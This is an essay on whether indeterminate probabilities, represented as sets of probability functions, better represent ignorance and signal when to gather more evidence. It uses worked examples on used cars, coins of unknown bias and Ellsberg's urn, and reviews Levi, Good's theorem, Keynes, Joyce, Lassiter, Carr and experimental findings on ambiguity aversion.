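# Indeterminate probabilities as a sign of ignorance and of the need for more data

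## Point estimates, sets of probabilities and the value of looking

People often have to act on a question they know little about when they could still learn more. Someone choosing a second-hand car, for example, can buy it now or have a mechanic inspect it first. The buyer could settle on the most reasonable single number for the chance that the car is sound and act on that. Alternatively, the buyer could accept that the evidence allows a range of numbers, say 40 to 80 per cent, and favours none of them. Such a range is called an indeterminate probability. Philosophers, statisticians and economists disagree about whether it represents ignorance better than a single number does, and about whether it is itself a sign that the agent should collect more data before acting.

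### Credences and credal sets

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Precise Bayesians hold that a rational agent's credences come from a single probability function, p. An agent who learns E, and nothing more, updates by conditioning, which replaces the old credence p(X) with p(X | E), equal to p(X and E) divided by p(E). Suppose the buyer's credence that the car is sound is 0.6, and the mechanic passes 90 per cent of sound cars and 30 per cent of faulty ones. The buyer's credence rises to 0.54/0.66, or about 0.82, if the car passes, and drops to about 0.18 if it fails.

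Precise Bayesians use expected utility to turn credences into choices. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the agent, and an option's expected utility is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by the agent's credences. Suppose a sound car would be a gain of 2,000 for the buyer and a faulty one a loss of 3,000. If the buyer's credence that the car is sound is 0.6, buying has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2,000 − 0.4 × 3,000 = 0, the same as walking away. The buyer should buy if that credence is above 0.6 and walk away if it is below.

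Critics of this picture doubt that evidence often supports such exact numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of global warming of more than four degrees by 2080: if 0.75 seems a fair credence, it is hard to see what could be wrong with 0.7497. The alternative is a credal set, a set of probability functions that together represent what the agent believes. The set is often compared to a committee, with each function representing the opinion of one fully opinionated member. The lower probability of a proposition is the smallest value that any member gives it, the upper probability is the largest, and the width is the difference between them. The buyer with the range above has a lower probability of 0.4, an upper probability of 0.8 and a width of 0.4. A probability that ranges over the whole interval from 0 to 1 is called vacuous.

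To update a credal set, the agent drops any member that gave the evidence a probability of zero and conditions each of the others separately in the usual way. After a pass from the mechanic, the member at 0.4 moves to 0.67 and the member at 0.8 moves to 0.92, so the width shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.26. After a fail, the range runs from 0.09 to 0.36. Width is an imperfect gauge of the weight of evidence, meaning how much relevant evidence the agent has, because the two end points leave out part of what a credal set contains, and that part matters for some decisions.

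### Three rules for acting on a range

With a probability range of 0.4 to 0.8, the expected utility of buying the car runs from −1,000 to 1,000. Buying is better under some probabilities in this range and walking away is better under others, so "maximise expected utility" no longer selects an option. The literature has several replacement rules, three of which matter most here.

Maximin expected utility, also called Γ-maximin, is the cautious rule. It selects the option whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. That figure is −1,000 for buying and 0 for walking away, so the buyer walks away. E-admissibility, the philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, permits any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. Buying is best at 0.8 and walking away is best at 0.4, so the buyer may do either. Maximality excludes an option only if some single alternative is better under every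 probability in the set. Neither option meets that standard here, so the buyer may again do either.

Being permitted to do either is different from being indifferent. A buyer with a precise probability of 0.6 is indifferent, so a discount of 1 would make buying the better option. The buyer with the range could get a discount of 50 and still be permitted to do either, since the expected utility of buying would then run from −950 to 1,050. Defenders of credal sets regard this as correct, because the two options are hard to compare and a small improvement to one of them does not change that.

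E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two options, as Troffaes (2007) points out in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives an example with a third option in which all three rules give different results. The example has two possible states of the world, and the probability of state 1 can be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75.

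| Option | Pays in state 1 | Pays in state 2 | Expected utility over the set | Maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.75 | excluded | permitted | permitted |
| g | 0 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | excluded | permitted | permitted |
| h | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | chosen | excluded | permitted |

Maximin selects the sure thing, h, because it is worth 0.4, while f and g could each be worth as little as 0.25. E-admissibility rules out only h. Whatever the true probability, one of the two states has a probability of at least 0.5, so either f or g is worth at least 0.5 and h is never best. Maximality permits all three, because neither f nor g beats h under every probability in the set. Bet f is worth less than 0.4 when state 1 is improbable, and g is worth less than 0.4 when state 2 is.

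The choice of h is open to question, because an agent could instead toss a fair coin to choose between f and g. This mixture has an expected utility of 0.5 under every member of the set, compared with 0.4 for h, so maximality and maximin both exclude h once the mixture is available. Troffaes uses a similar argument in favour of E-admissibility. The bets f and g have the same wide range, but the mixture's value is constant because whenever one bet is worth less, the other is worth correspondingly more. Only the full set of functions shows this relation, which is lost if each bet is described by a separate interval.

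How a range of probabilities bears on gathering data depends on the decision rule. Troffaes notes that under E-admissibility or maximality, a smaller credal set leads to a smaller set of acceptable options. If the best option differs across the probabilities in the set, the decision is unsettled, and evidence that narrows the set can settle it. In the car example, buying is better under every probability in the set if the car passes the mechanic's inspection, and walking away is better under every one if it fails. Maximin usually returns a single option even in complete ignorance, so the width of the range does not show up as an unsettled choice.

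### Levi's distinction

So far the range could mean two different things, and Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, complained that Bayesians confuse them. Suppose the buyer has a sharp credence, such as 0.62, but nobody, including the buyer, can measure it well. Questions and trial bets might show only that it lies between 0.55 and 0.7. Levi calls such a credence imprecise. The set of functions is then a list of rival hypotheses about the one function inside a black box. A precise Bayesian can accept all of this without giving up the claim that the buyer has a single sharp credence, since nobody expects to measure beliefs or lengths perfectly.

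An indeterminate credence, in Levi's sense, is one where the box itself contains several functions. The agent may know their own mind perfectly and still regard each of those functions as permissible for working out expected utilities. Refusing to name a number can then come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that any number would go beyond the evidence. Levi insists that this is a claim about ideal rationality and has nothing to do with human frailty: "even superhumans" ought sometimes to lack a single probability function. (Many authors, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy among them, now use "imprecise" for both cases, which makes the older papers easy to misread.)

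An agent might choose between h and f, and in a separate decision between h and g, and take the sure 0.4 both times. Choosing h over f makes sense only if the probability of state 1 is at most 0.4, and choosing h over g only if it is at least 0.6. No single function in the black box can justify both choices, so an agent who has a sharp credence but trouble measuring it has made a mistake. On Levi's view neither choice is a mistake, because each is best, or tied for best, according to some permissible function, and nothing obliges the agent to use the same function in two separate decisions.

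The distinction also affects what would narrow the range. If the range reflects difficulty in measuring the buyer's credence, asking the buyer better questions would narrow it, but if the credence itself is indeterminate, only evidence about the car will help. Any argument that wide ranges call for more sampling therefore depends on Levi's indeterminate reading, or something close to it.

It is harder to say whether ideal agents should ever be in that state. The main argument in favour is that picking a number inside the range is arbitrary, yet the pick can decide what the agent does. In an example from Troffaes, a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70, and the agent chooses among six options with different payoffs. One option is best if the probability is below 2/5, another if it is between 2/5 and 2/3, and a third if it is above 2/3. An agent who "just picks" 0.39 instead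 of 0.41 ends up with a different option, with no evidence to justify the difference. Precise Bayesians can reply that the agent has to do something anyway. E-admissibility permits the same three options, and choosing among them without further guidance seems no less arbitrary than choosing among numbers. Levi's answer is to allow secondary tests, such as taking the E-admissible option with the best worst case. Such tests reduce the number of permitted options, but they need their own defence.

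### Good's theorem

A single probability function can also explain why an ignorant agent should look before acting, so the need to explain this is not a strong argument for sets of probabilities. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, that an agent with a single probability function never does worse in expectation by collecting free evidence before a choice.

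*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts the puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer that Good was answering. Ayer was attacking the view that probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that view, a horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it and another given that fact and many others, and both are correct. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer the probability based on more evidence. Good replied that a bettor who does so can expect to make better choices. Frank Ramsey had already reached much the same result in two manuscript pages from the 1920s, Janina Hosiasson had published a version in 1931, and L. J. Savage had proved one in 1954.

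The proof is short. Take a table with one row for each option and one column for each possible result of the observation. In each cell write the option's expected utility given that result, multiplied by the probability of the result. Call the entry for option j and result k g(j, k). An agent who does not look must pick one row and keep it whatever the truth turns out to be, so the best they can do is the largest row total. An agent who looks finds out which column they are in and can take the largest entry there, so their expected utility is the sum of the column maxima. And it is always true that

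Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k),

because in every column the largest entry is at least as big as the entry in any row the agent might have stuck with. In the words of Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, the "average of maximums" is never less than the maximum average. Put less formally, an agent who looks can always ignore the result and do what they would have done anyway. Looking has positive value when some possible result would change the choice for the better, and no value when one option is best whatever the result.

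Bradley and Steele give a simple case. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. The agent may bet on black, which gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before deciding, the agent may find out for free which urn was chosen.

| | Urn X | Urn Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 3 | −1 | 1 |
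| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice once the urn is known | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Without looking, the agent bets and expects 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. After looking, the agent bets if the coin has picked X and declines if it has picked Y, so the expected payoff with looking is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. The information is therefore worth 0.5, and a rational agent would pay up to that amount for it. The gain is in expectation only. If the coin has picked Y, looking lowers the agent's expected payoff from 1 to 0, but the agent avoids losing 1 on the bet.

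Bradley and Steele also consider urns of mixed colours, with eight black marbles and two white in X and the reverse in Y. The bet is then worth 2.2 on X and −0.2 on Y. Looking still raises the expectation, but only from 1 to 1.1, because the loss it avoids is much smaller. If the split is seven to three, the bet is worth 1.8 on X and 0.2 on Y. The agent would then bet either way, so knowing the urn has no value, even though it still gives the agent a good deal of information about the marble's colour.

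The theorem depends on assumptions that Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. The agent must be certain that they will condition on whatever they learn and then choose the best option. Looking must also leave the situation unchanged. This condition fails in a film Skyrms describes, in which Costello, whose job is to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it. The evidence must also be free, meaning that the outcomes are worth the same to an informed agent as to an uninformed one. A friend who reveals the ending of a novel breaks that condition. These conditions are not very demanding for marbles or used cars. For indeterminate probabilities, the most important assumption is that the agent starts with a single probability function. With a credal set the guarantee can fail, and under maximin an agent may even pay to avoid free evidence.

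### Two questions to keep apart

Precise Bayesians can use Good's theorem to answer the claim that an agent needs a range of probabilities to know when to gather more evidence. Suppose the car buyer has a single credence of 0.6, so that buying and walking away both have an expected utility of 0. With an inspection, the buyer would buy after a pass and walk away after a fail, and the expected utility of that plan is 0.54 × 2,000 − 0.12 × 3,000, or 720. The buyer should therefore pay up to 720 for the mechanic. At a credence of 0.95, the inspection has no value, since the buyer would buy the car even after a fail. A single probability function thus seems enough to represent both the buyer's ignorance and the point at which reducing it is no longer worthwhile.

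One can therefore accept that a set should represent ignorance and still deny that an agent with such a set should sample. A credal set gives no ranking of options until the agent adds a decision rule, and the value of looking depends on that rule. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) formally distinguishes two quantities. The first is what information is worth to someone who follows a particular rule, such as maximin. The second is the range of ordinary values found by doing the precise Bayesian's calculation once for each member of the set. Iskandar shows that the maximin value can be higher than every value in that range, so it can't be read off from the range's end points.

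In the car example, the ordinary value of the inspection rises from 180 at a credence of 0.4 to 720 at 0.6, then falls to 260 at 0.8. The inspection has some value at every credence in the set, so if the mechanic charges 100, a buyer with the range has the same reason to pay as a buyer with any precise credence inside it. At a price of 400, the inspection is worth buying at some credences in the set but not at others, as was true of the car itself. The range would make a difference of its own only if, in some decisions, it gave the agent a good reason to look, or to hold off, that a sensible single prior would miss.

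## Two coins with the same probability: can one number show ignorance?

Suppose an agent has two coins. The agent knows that the first is fair, meaning that its bias (its chance of landing heads) is 0.5. The second comes from a factory that makes coins of every possible bias, and the agent has never seen anyone toss it. A precise Bayesian may well give heads a credence of 0.5 for both coins. The credence for the first comes from knowledge of the coin, while the credence for the second comes from symmetry, since the agent has no more reason to expect heads than tails. If the agent's state of mind consisted only of that credence, the agent couldn't tell that only the second coin is worth studying before a bet.

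### The weight of evidence

The two coins differ in what the economist John Maynard Keynes called the weight of the evidence. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes observed that new evidence can raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but that either way it adds weight, because it gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". Later writers contrast weight with balance, the direction in which the evidence points. The evidence about the two coins is equally balanced, but there is much more of it for the first.

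Keynes doubted that weight could be measured in general, and thought one could compare the weights of two arguments "only in a restricted class of cases". He still thought weight mattered in practice. In the *General Theory* he warned against relying heavily on matters that are "very uncertain". As Runde notes in *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990), Keynes explains in a footnote that "very uncertain" does not mean "very improbable", and refers the reader to his chapter on weight.

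Karl Popper turned the same observation into an objection to every theory that treats probability as rational degree of belief. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, retells this "paradox of ideal evidence" with a coin of unknown bias. An agent has a credence of 0.5 that some future toss will land heads. The agent then learns that 1,500 of 3,000 tosses landed heads, and the credence stays at 0.5. Peden finds two complaints in this example. The first is that, on the usual definition, evidence is relevant to a claim only if it changes the claim's probability, so 3,000 tosses of a coin would be irrelevant to the next toss of the same coin. The second is that the credence doesn't represent the agent's change from having no evidence to having a great deal of evenly balanced evidence.

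### Joyce's argument for a set

The philosopher James Joyce concludes that the agent's state should be {0.5} for the fair coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the unseen one, because nothing the agent knows rules out any bias in that coin. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2010) quotes him calling imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on work by Franz Huber, measures how far the evidence is silent on a claim as 1 minus the lower probability of the claim minus the lower probability of its negation, which equals the width of the interval. This measure is 0 for the fair coin and 1 for the unseen one. For a precise Bayesian it is always 0, as if evidence were never silent on any claim.

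Joyce also has a more specific complaint. Suppose the agent reaches 0.5 by spreading belief evenly over all the coin's possible biases (a uniform prior). Every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, then has probability 1/101, so the probability of fewer than 17 heads is 17/101. This is 1/606 higher than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce asks whether the agent knows enough to call it a mistake to put $100 on the die instead of on fewer than 17 heads. It is hard to say yes, because the agent has an exact opinion about 100 tosses while knowing nothing about the coin. Carr (2019) sets out to answer this complaint in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*.

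### What one free toss is worth

A precise Bayesian can use the same example to answer Keynes and Popper. If the coin is known to be fair, the probability of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is about one in a trillion. An agent who gives heads 0.5 for both coins therefore has very different credences about runs of tosses for each coin. The agent's single probability function already distinguishes the coins, though not in the credence about the next toss.

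Philosophers use "resilience" to mean how little a credence would move in response to new evidence. In Carr's example, an agent learns that the last three tosses all landed heads. The agent's credence that the next toss will land heads stays at 0.5 if the agent is certain that the coin is fair, but rises to 0.8 with the uniform prior.

A bet shows how this affects the decision whether to look. Suppose the agent may stake 1 at even money on either side of the next toss, or decline, and may watch one free toss first. Without the free toss, the agent's credence is 0.5 and every option has an expected value of 0. Under the uniform prior, seeing heads raises the credence in heads to 2/3, and seeing tails raises the credence in tails to 2/3. The agent then bets on whichever side came up and expects to gain 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so the free toss is worth 1/3.

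An agent who has never seen this coin but has handled many ordinary ones may be fairly sure that its bias is close to 0.5. A Beta(500,500) prior would describe such an agent. Someone with a uniform prior would reach the same state after seeing 499 heads and 499 tails. A single head then moves the credence only to 501/1001, and the toss is worth 1/1001.

| Belief about the coin | Credence in heads | After seeing one head | Value of the free toss |
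|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Beta(500,500) | 0.5 | about 0.5005 | 1/1001 |
| Uniform over all biases | 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Two heads or two tails, equally likely | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The gains in the last column can be calculated from the coin's bias, θ. Betting on whichever side the free toss showed wins with probability θ² + (1 − θ)², which gives an expected gain of (2θ − 1)². If the agent's credence in heads is 0.5, the average of this gain over the agent's beliefs about θ is four times the variance of θ (its average squared distance from the mean). A toss is therefore worth more when the agent's beliefs are spread more widely over the possible biases.

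This also considerably weakens Popper's paradox. Under the uniform prior, 1,500 heads in 3,000 tosses leave the credence in heads at 0.5, but the probability that the next two tosses both land heads drops from 1/3 to just over 1/4. The value of one further toss before the bet drops from 1/3 to 1/3003. The 3,000 tosses are therefore relevant to many claims about the coin, including the claim that it is worthwhile to keep tossing it, even though they don't change the credence in heads.

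The calculation can also guide how much to sample. Under the uniform prior, knowing the bias exactly would be worth 1/2 for this bet, and a single toss provides two thirds of that value. A second toss adds nothing, because it either agrees with the first and leaves the bet unchanged, or cancels it and returns the agent to 0.5. A third toss raises the total gain to 0.4. As with the mechanic's inspection, a single prior is enough to show the need for data.

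### Scarce evidence and conflicting evidence

The width of a range might still be a simpler and more direct gauge of ignorance. The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed measuring weight by width, and Peden defends a version on which weight is 1 minus the width. This measure works well for Popper's coin. Before the 3,000 tosses, the range is 0 to 1, so the weight is 0. If the agent afterwards puts the long-run frequency of heads between 0.47 and 0.53, the weight is 0.94.

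Conflicting evidence is a problem for this measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two equally reliable witnesses, one who says a coin favours heads and one who says it favours tails. An agent who hears both has more evidence than before, but the range may still be very wide. Peden discusses a more striking example from Teddy Seidenfeld, in which someone tests a hypothesis about the volume of a hollow cube. Filling the cube with liquid gives the hypothesis a probability between 0.01 and 0.03. Measuring a rod cut to the length of an edge would, on its own, give a probability between 0.97 and 0.99. If the agent has no data on how often the hypothesis is true when the two methods give these results, Kyburg's system gives a range from 0.01 to 0.99, so the second measurement reduces the weight from 0.98 to 0.02.

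Peden accepts this result. In his view, the agent has more relevant statements after the second measurement, but the evidence as a whole is less informative about the cube. He uses an example from Brian Weatherson, in which a poker player who knows only the composition of the deck can give an exact probability, 40 in 2,598,960, that an opponent holds a straight flush. Once the player has also seen the opponent's face and heard their tone of voice, they may no longer be able to give an exact figure. These are plausible descriptions of how evidence can become less clear, but they conflict with Keynes, who wrote that new evidence always increases weight. Width here measures something closer to how far the evidence agrees on an answer than to how much evidence there is.

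An agent with two contradictory reports has every reason to check again, which is an argument for measuring agreement, but width does not measure how strong that reason is. Suppose one witness puts the coin's bias at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be right. Seeing a free toss before the even-money bet is then worth 0.64. For another agent, who has no witnesses and spreads belief evenly over biases from 0.1 to 0.9, the toss is worth about 0.21. Both agents have a credence of 0.5 in heads and the same range of biases, but the toss is worth three times as much to the first because it will very probably point to the witness who is right.

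This is awkward for Keynes's weight too. The agent with two witnesses has more evidence than the other agent but also has more to gain from a toss. How much evidence someone has does not determine how much they need, which depends on which possibilities remain and how well the available test can separate them.

### Whether a set can learn

Lassiter (2019), in *Representing credal imprecision*, argues that a single prior represents ignorance better than a set of priors does, as long as the single prior is hierarchical. A hierarchical prior covers both an outcome and the unknown quantities it depends on, such as the bias of a coin. In Lassiter's example, someone may think that two football teams are evenly matched because they have often played each other, or may know nothing about either team. The probability that team A wins is 0.5 in both cases. Lassiter's model gives each team an unknown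 level of skill, and its performance on the day varies a little around that level. Before any matches, the difference in skill could be large in either direction, but after each team has won 15 of 30 matches, the difference is probably small. The 0.5 summarizes these beliefs about skill, and Lassiter denies that having it commits anyone to a definite stand.

Lassiter's main objection to sets is about learning. Suppose an agent's set for the unseen coin contains every Beta prior, so that the probability of heads may be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent then sees 150 heads in 300 tosses. Someone who started from a uniform prior would now be about 95 per cent sure that the bias is between 0.44 and 0.56. But some priors in the set are so extreme that 300 tosses barely change them, and every number strictly between 0 and 1 is still the probability of heads on some member of the set, so the range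 has lost only its end points. Each prior is updated separately, and none counts for less because it gave the observed result a minute probability. Lassiter's remedy is to put a probability distribution over the priors, so that those that predicted badly count for less, but this turns the set back into a single prior.

The same difficulty means that the widest range gives the agent no signal to sample, although one would expect the signal to be strongest at the extreme of ignorance. Suppose an agent with this set is offered the even-money bet and uses maximin. Every bet has a worst-case expected value of −1 before the free toss, so the agent declines. After the toss, the worst case is still as close to −1 as one likes, so the agent declines again. The toss is therefore worth nothing to this agent, just as it is to someone who knows that the coin is fair. E-admissibility and maximality do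 no better, because they leave the agent as undecided after the toss as before.

Defenders of sets can leave out the priors that respond least to evidence, and the remaining ones will then converge as the tosses come in. Lassiter objects that this amounts to "pretending to know something that we don't", which is what the set was supposed to avoid. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this as a dilemma for anyone who wants beliefs to reflect only the evidence, since the agent must either fail to learn or go beyond the evidence in order to learn. Joyce has considered conceding that rational learning from total ignorance is impossible. Lassiter thinks this concession is unacceptable, because everyone was once totally ignorant about almost everything, and it would follow that none of our beliefs are rational. Defenders of sets would do better to admit some assumptions,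 which is reasonable but weakens the charge that precise Bayesians are the ones who invent information.

### Where the prior comes from

Defenders of sets still make that charge. The values of 1/3 and 1/1001 came from particular priors over the bias, and they ask what justifies those priors. Ordinary experience with coins supports something like Beta(500,500) for a coin from a shop till, but there is no such experience with coins from the strange factory. A uniform prior spreads belief evenly over the bias but not over the odds of heads, so it is less neutral than it looks. Statisticians also commonly use the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½,½), for cases of ignorance. It puts more belief near 0 and 1, and under it the free toss is worth 1/2.

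If someone charges 0.4 for the toss, an agent with the Jeffreys prior should pay and an agent with the uniform prior should refuse. Both claim to know nothing about the coin and both have a credence of 0.5 in heads. An agent could put a further prior over the two priors, but this only yields a third number, and the choice of weights needs justification just as the choice of prior did.

Lassiter concedes that no general principle determines the right prior, but argues that nobody can learn without some assumptions, so an agent who waits for a rational justification before adopting a prior will never learn. He concludes that choosing arbitrarily is rational if the alternative is certain failure. This seems right as a defence of having some prior, but less convincing as a defence of acting on one particular prior when an equally reasonable one would reverse the decision.

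Carr instead argues that the charge of arbitrariness also applies to ranges of probabilities. In Elga's example, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Someone who finds it absurd to have a credence of exactly 0.44 that toothpaste comes next might adopt the range 0.2 to 0.8, but the evidence does not favour 0.8 over 0.80001 as the upper end. Using the range from 0 to 1 whenever the objective chance is unknown would make nearly every uncertain belief vacuous. The most natural repair is to blur the edges of the range by giving some probabilities in it more weight than others. Carr argues that these weights are just the agent's own credences about which probabilities the evidence supports, and that an agent can have those while also having a precise credence about the toothpaste.

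Carr also denies that unclear evidence calls for an imprecise credence. Suppose I promise to pay you £100 if you wear neon yellow trousers to your lecture, and you turn up in trousers that are a borderline case. It may be indeterminate whether I have to pay, but it doesn't follow that I have to pay indeterminately, say by hiding the money somewhere near you. Similarly, the evidence may not settle which precise credence is rational, but that doesn't require anyone to have an imprecise one. And an agent with a credence of 0.5 that the unseen coin will land heads isn't claiming that its bias is 0.5, and can consistently say, "I doubt that the coin is fair."

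These arguments show that, contrary to Joyce, a precise credence is not a false claim to knowledge. They help less with the question of what to pay for a toss. On Carr's view, an agent with a uniform prior refuses to pay 0.4 but may be unsure whether the rational prior is a different one that would have had them pay. Carr suggests that such doubts do not normally affect what it is rational to do. A defender of sets will answer that they should. If the agent's set consists of the uniform and Jeffreys priors, its members agree about buying a toss at 0.2 and disagree at 0.4, just as the car buyer's range settled some of the mechanic's prices and not others. This set is indeterminate about how fast the agent should learn, but not about the next toss, since both priors give heads a probability of 0.5.

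So the two coins count against one common argument for indeterminate probabilities. Precise Bayesians can tell the coins apart, and can say which one to toss first and roughly when to stop. But the evidence does not give them the prior that fixes the exact value of tossing, and a moderately wide set of priors is one honest way to show that. A simpler puzzle also remains. If the agent gets no free toss and has to stake 1 on heads with one of the coins, both bets have the same expected value at a credence of 0.5, however resilient that credence is. Many people would still rather bet on the coin they know to be fair, and Lassiter admits that a hierarchical prior, combined with ordinary expected utility, does not readily explain why.

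## Ellsberg's urn: declining a bet whose odds are unknown

Precise Bayesians can treat a preference for the coin known to be fair as a way of breaking a tie. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices that no assignment of probabilities can account for, even allowing for ties. He argued that many reasonable people make these choices deliberately.

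### Four bets on one urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent chooses between bets I and II on the colour of a ball drawn at random, and then between bets III and IV. Every bet pays 1 if it wins and nothing if it loses.

| Bet | Wins on | Probability of winning | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
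| II | blue | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, taking the known chance both times. Let r, b and y be an agent's credences in red, blue and yellow. An expected utility maximiser who prefers I to II must have r > b. Preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. No numbers satisfy both conditions. Bets III and IV add the same prize for yellow to bets I and II respectively, so the addition cannot reverse a precise Bayesian's preference.

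An agent with r = b = 1/3 would be indifferent in both choices and could break both ties in favour of the known chance. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, replies that this preference persists under small changes that would break the ties. It seems just as natural with 89 or 91 balls in the urn, 30 of them red, or with a slightly larger prize for blue.

A credal set fits the pattern. Every member gives red 1/3, while blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 and yellow makes up the rest. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, then selects I over II and IV over III, as the last column shows. E-admissibility also permits the pattern, but it equally permits II and III, so it does not explain why people tend to prefer the known chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the defence works only if the credence is indeterminate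 in Levi's sense, since no single probability function fits both choices.

### How many people choose this way

The pattern is common in experiments but far from universal. *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012) measured how many red balls it took to make people indifferent between the known and unknown bets. To the experimenters' surprise, the principle of insufficient reason, which treats blue and yellow as equally likely, predicted choices best, and much better than maximin. *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (2015) reports experiments with more than 500 participants. They avoided unknown odds when they had a moderate probability of gaining something, but not generally when the bets involved losses or less likely outcomes, as they would have if they always focused on the worst case.

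Some experiments may also understate people's aversion to unknown odds. Experimenters often let subjects make several choices and pay out on one picked at random. Suppose a subject takes II and III on the same ball, and a coin toss decides which bet counts. One of the two bets wins whichever colour is drawn, so the subject has an even chance of the prize regardless of the unknown proportion. A subject who dislikes unknown odds can therefore look indifferent to them. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, estimate that about half of their ambiguity-averse subjects combined their choices in this way.

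The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain the choices without indeterminate probabilities. In ordinary life, people who offer bets often know something about the odds or can influence them. Someone offered a bet on blue may suspect that the urn holds few blue balls, and someone offered a bet against blue may suspect that it holds many. The offer then counts as evidence, and a single probability function can fit each choice.

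Chen's *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* gives this explanation some support. In the usual experiment, somebody else knows the contents of the urn. When Chen removed this difference in knowledge but left the odds unknown, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet. But suspicion cannot fully explain the aversion. In Trautmann and Zeckhauser's *Shunning uncertainty* (2013), students at Tilburg University filled two bags themselves. They put five red and five black poker chips in one bag, then filled the other blindfolded with ten chips from a box of 50 red and 50 black. Both bags gave an even chance of winning €10, and the students could bet on either colour, so nobody could have rigged the bet against them. Still, only 7 of 31 chose the unknown bag.

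### Looking into the urn first

An agent who refuses to bet on blue may still choose to find out more about it. Suppose the agent must choose between bets I and II but can first see a ball drawn and replaced. A precise Bayesian who thinks every number of blue balls from 0 to 60 is equally likely initially gives each bet an expected utility of 1/3. If the ball is blue, the agent's credence in blue rises to about 0.45, and the agent bets on blue. If it is yellow, the agent bets on red, and if it is red, the two bets remain tied. Seeing the draw before choosing raises expected utility by about 0.04, and counting all the balls would raise it by about 0.08.

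With the unseen coin, a free toss was worth nothing to a maximin agent who had the widest range. If the credal set for the urn contains every possible opinion about its contents, including certainty that none of the balls is blue, even a full count is worth nothing to such an agent. In the worst case the count finds no blue balls, and the agent bets on red for an expected payoff of 1/3, the same as without the count. The agent would therefore pay nothing for the count, even though it would bet on blue if it learned that there were 50 blue balls. E-admissibility is looser and permits paying up to 1/6 for the count, which is its value under a member of the set that assigns probability 1/2 to no blue balls and 1/2 to 60. It also permits refusing at any price above zero, because the count has no value under a member that is already certain of the contents.

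So the range explains why an agent might avoid the bet with unknown odds, but none of these rules makes the agent pay anything to investigate it.

### Do people use the chance to learn?

Trautmann and Zeckhauser tested whether people notice that an unknown option can be worth trying because they can learn from it. Students in two further groups, 68 in all, each chose one bag and bet on it twice, replacing the chip between bets. Each correct guess won €10. The known bag had an expected total of €10. With the unknown bag of ten chips, a student who placed the second bet on the colour drawn first would win it 54.5 per cent of the time, which raised the expected total to €10.45. One group's bags held only four chips, so the first draw gave more information and the unknown bag's expected total was about €11.20.

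Only 13 of 33 students chose the unknown bag when it held ten chips, and only 10 of 35 chose it when it held four. Caution cannot justify avoiding the unknown bag, even for a student who has no idea what it contains. The student could toss a coin to pick the first colour, which gives an even chance of winning whatever the mixture. The second bet could then be on the colour that was drawn first. If a fraction r of the chips is red, this second bet wins with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is never below 1/2. The unknown bag is therefore at least as good as the known one for every mixture, and better unless the colours are equally balanced.

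Of the 23 students who chose the unknown bag, nine bet against the evidence on the second draw, either by abandoning a colour that had just come up or by sticking with one that had not. Many people seem to expect a run of luck to even out, which is a mistake with either bag but a worse one with the unknown bag.

The students may have overlooked the chance to learn, so in a second experiment Trautmann and Zeckhauser made 47 students draw a chip from each bag and guess its majority colour before choosing a bag for a single bet. Only 17 chose the unknown bag, although betting on the colour they had drawn from it would have won 54.5 per cent of the time. Of the 35 who said that the unknown bag probably held more of the colour they had drawn, 23 still chose the known bag. Some explained that the known bag was sure to contain five red chips, while the unknown bag was sure to contain only the one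 they had seen. This maximin reasoning discards most of the evidence, because drawing a red chip also makes seven reds much more probable than three.

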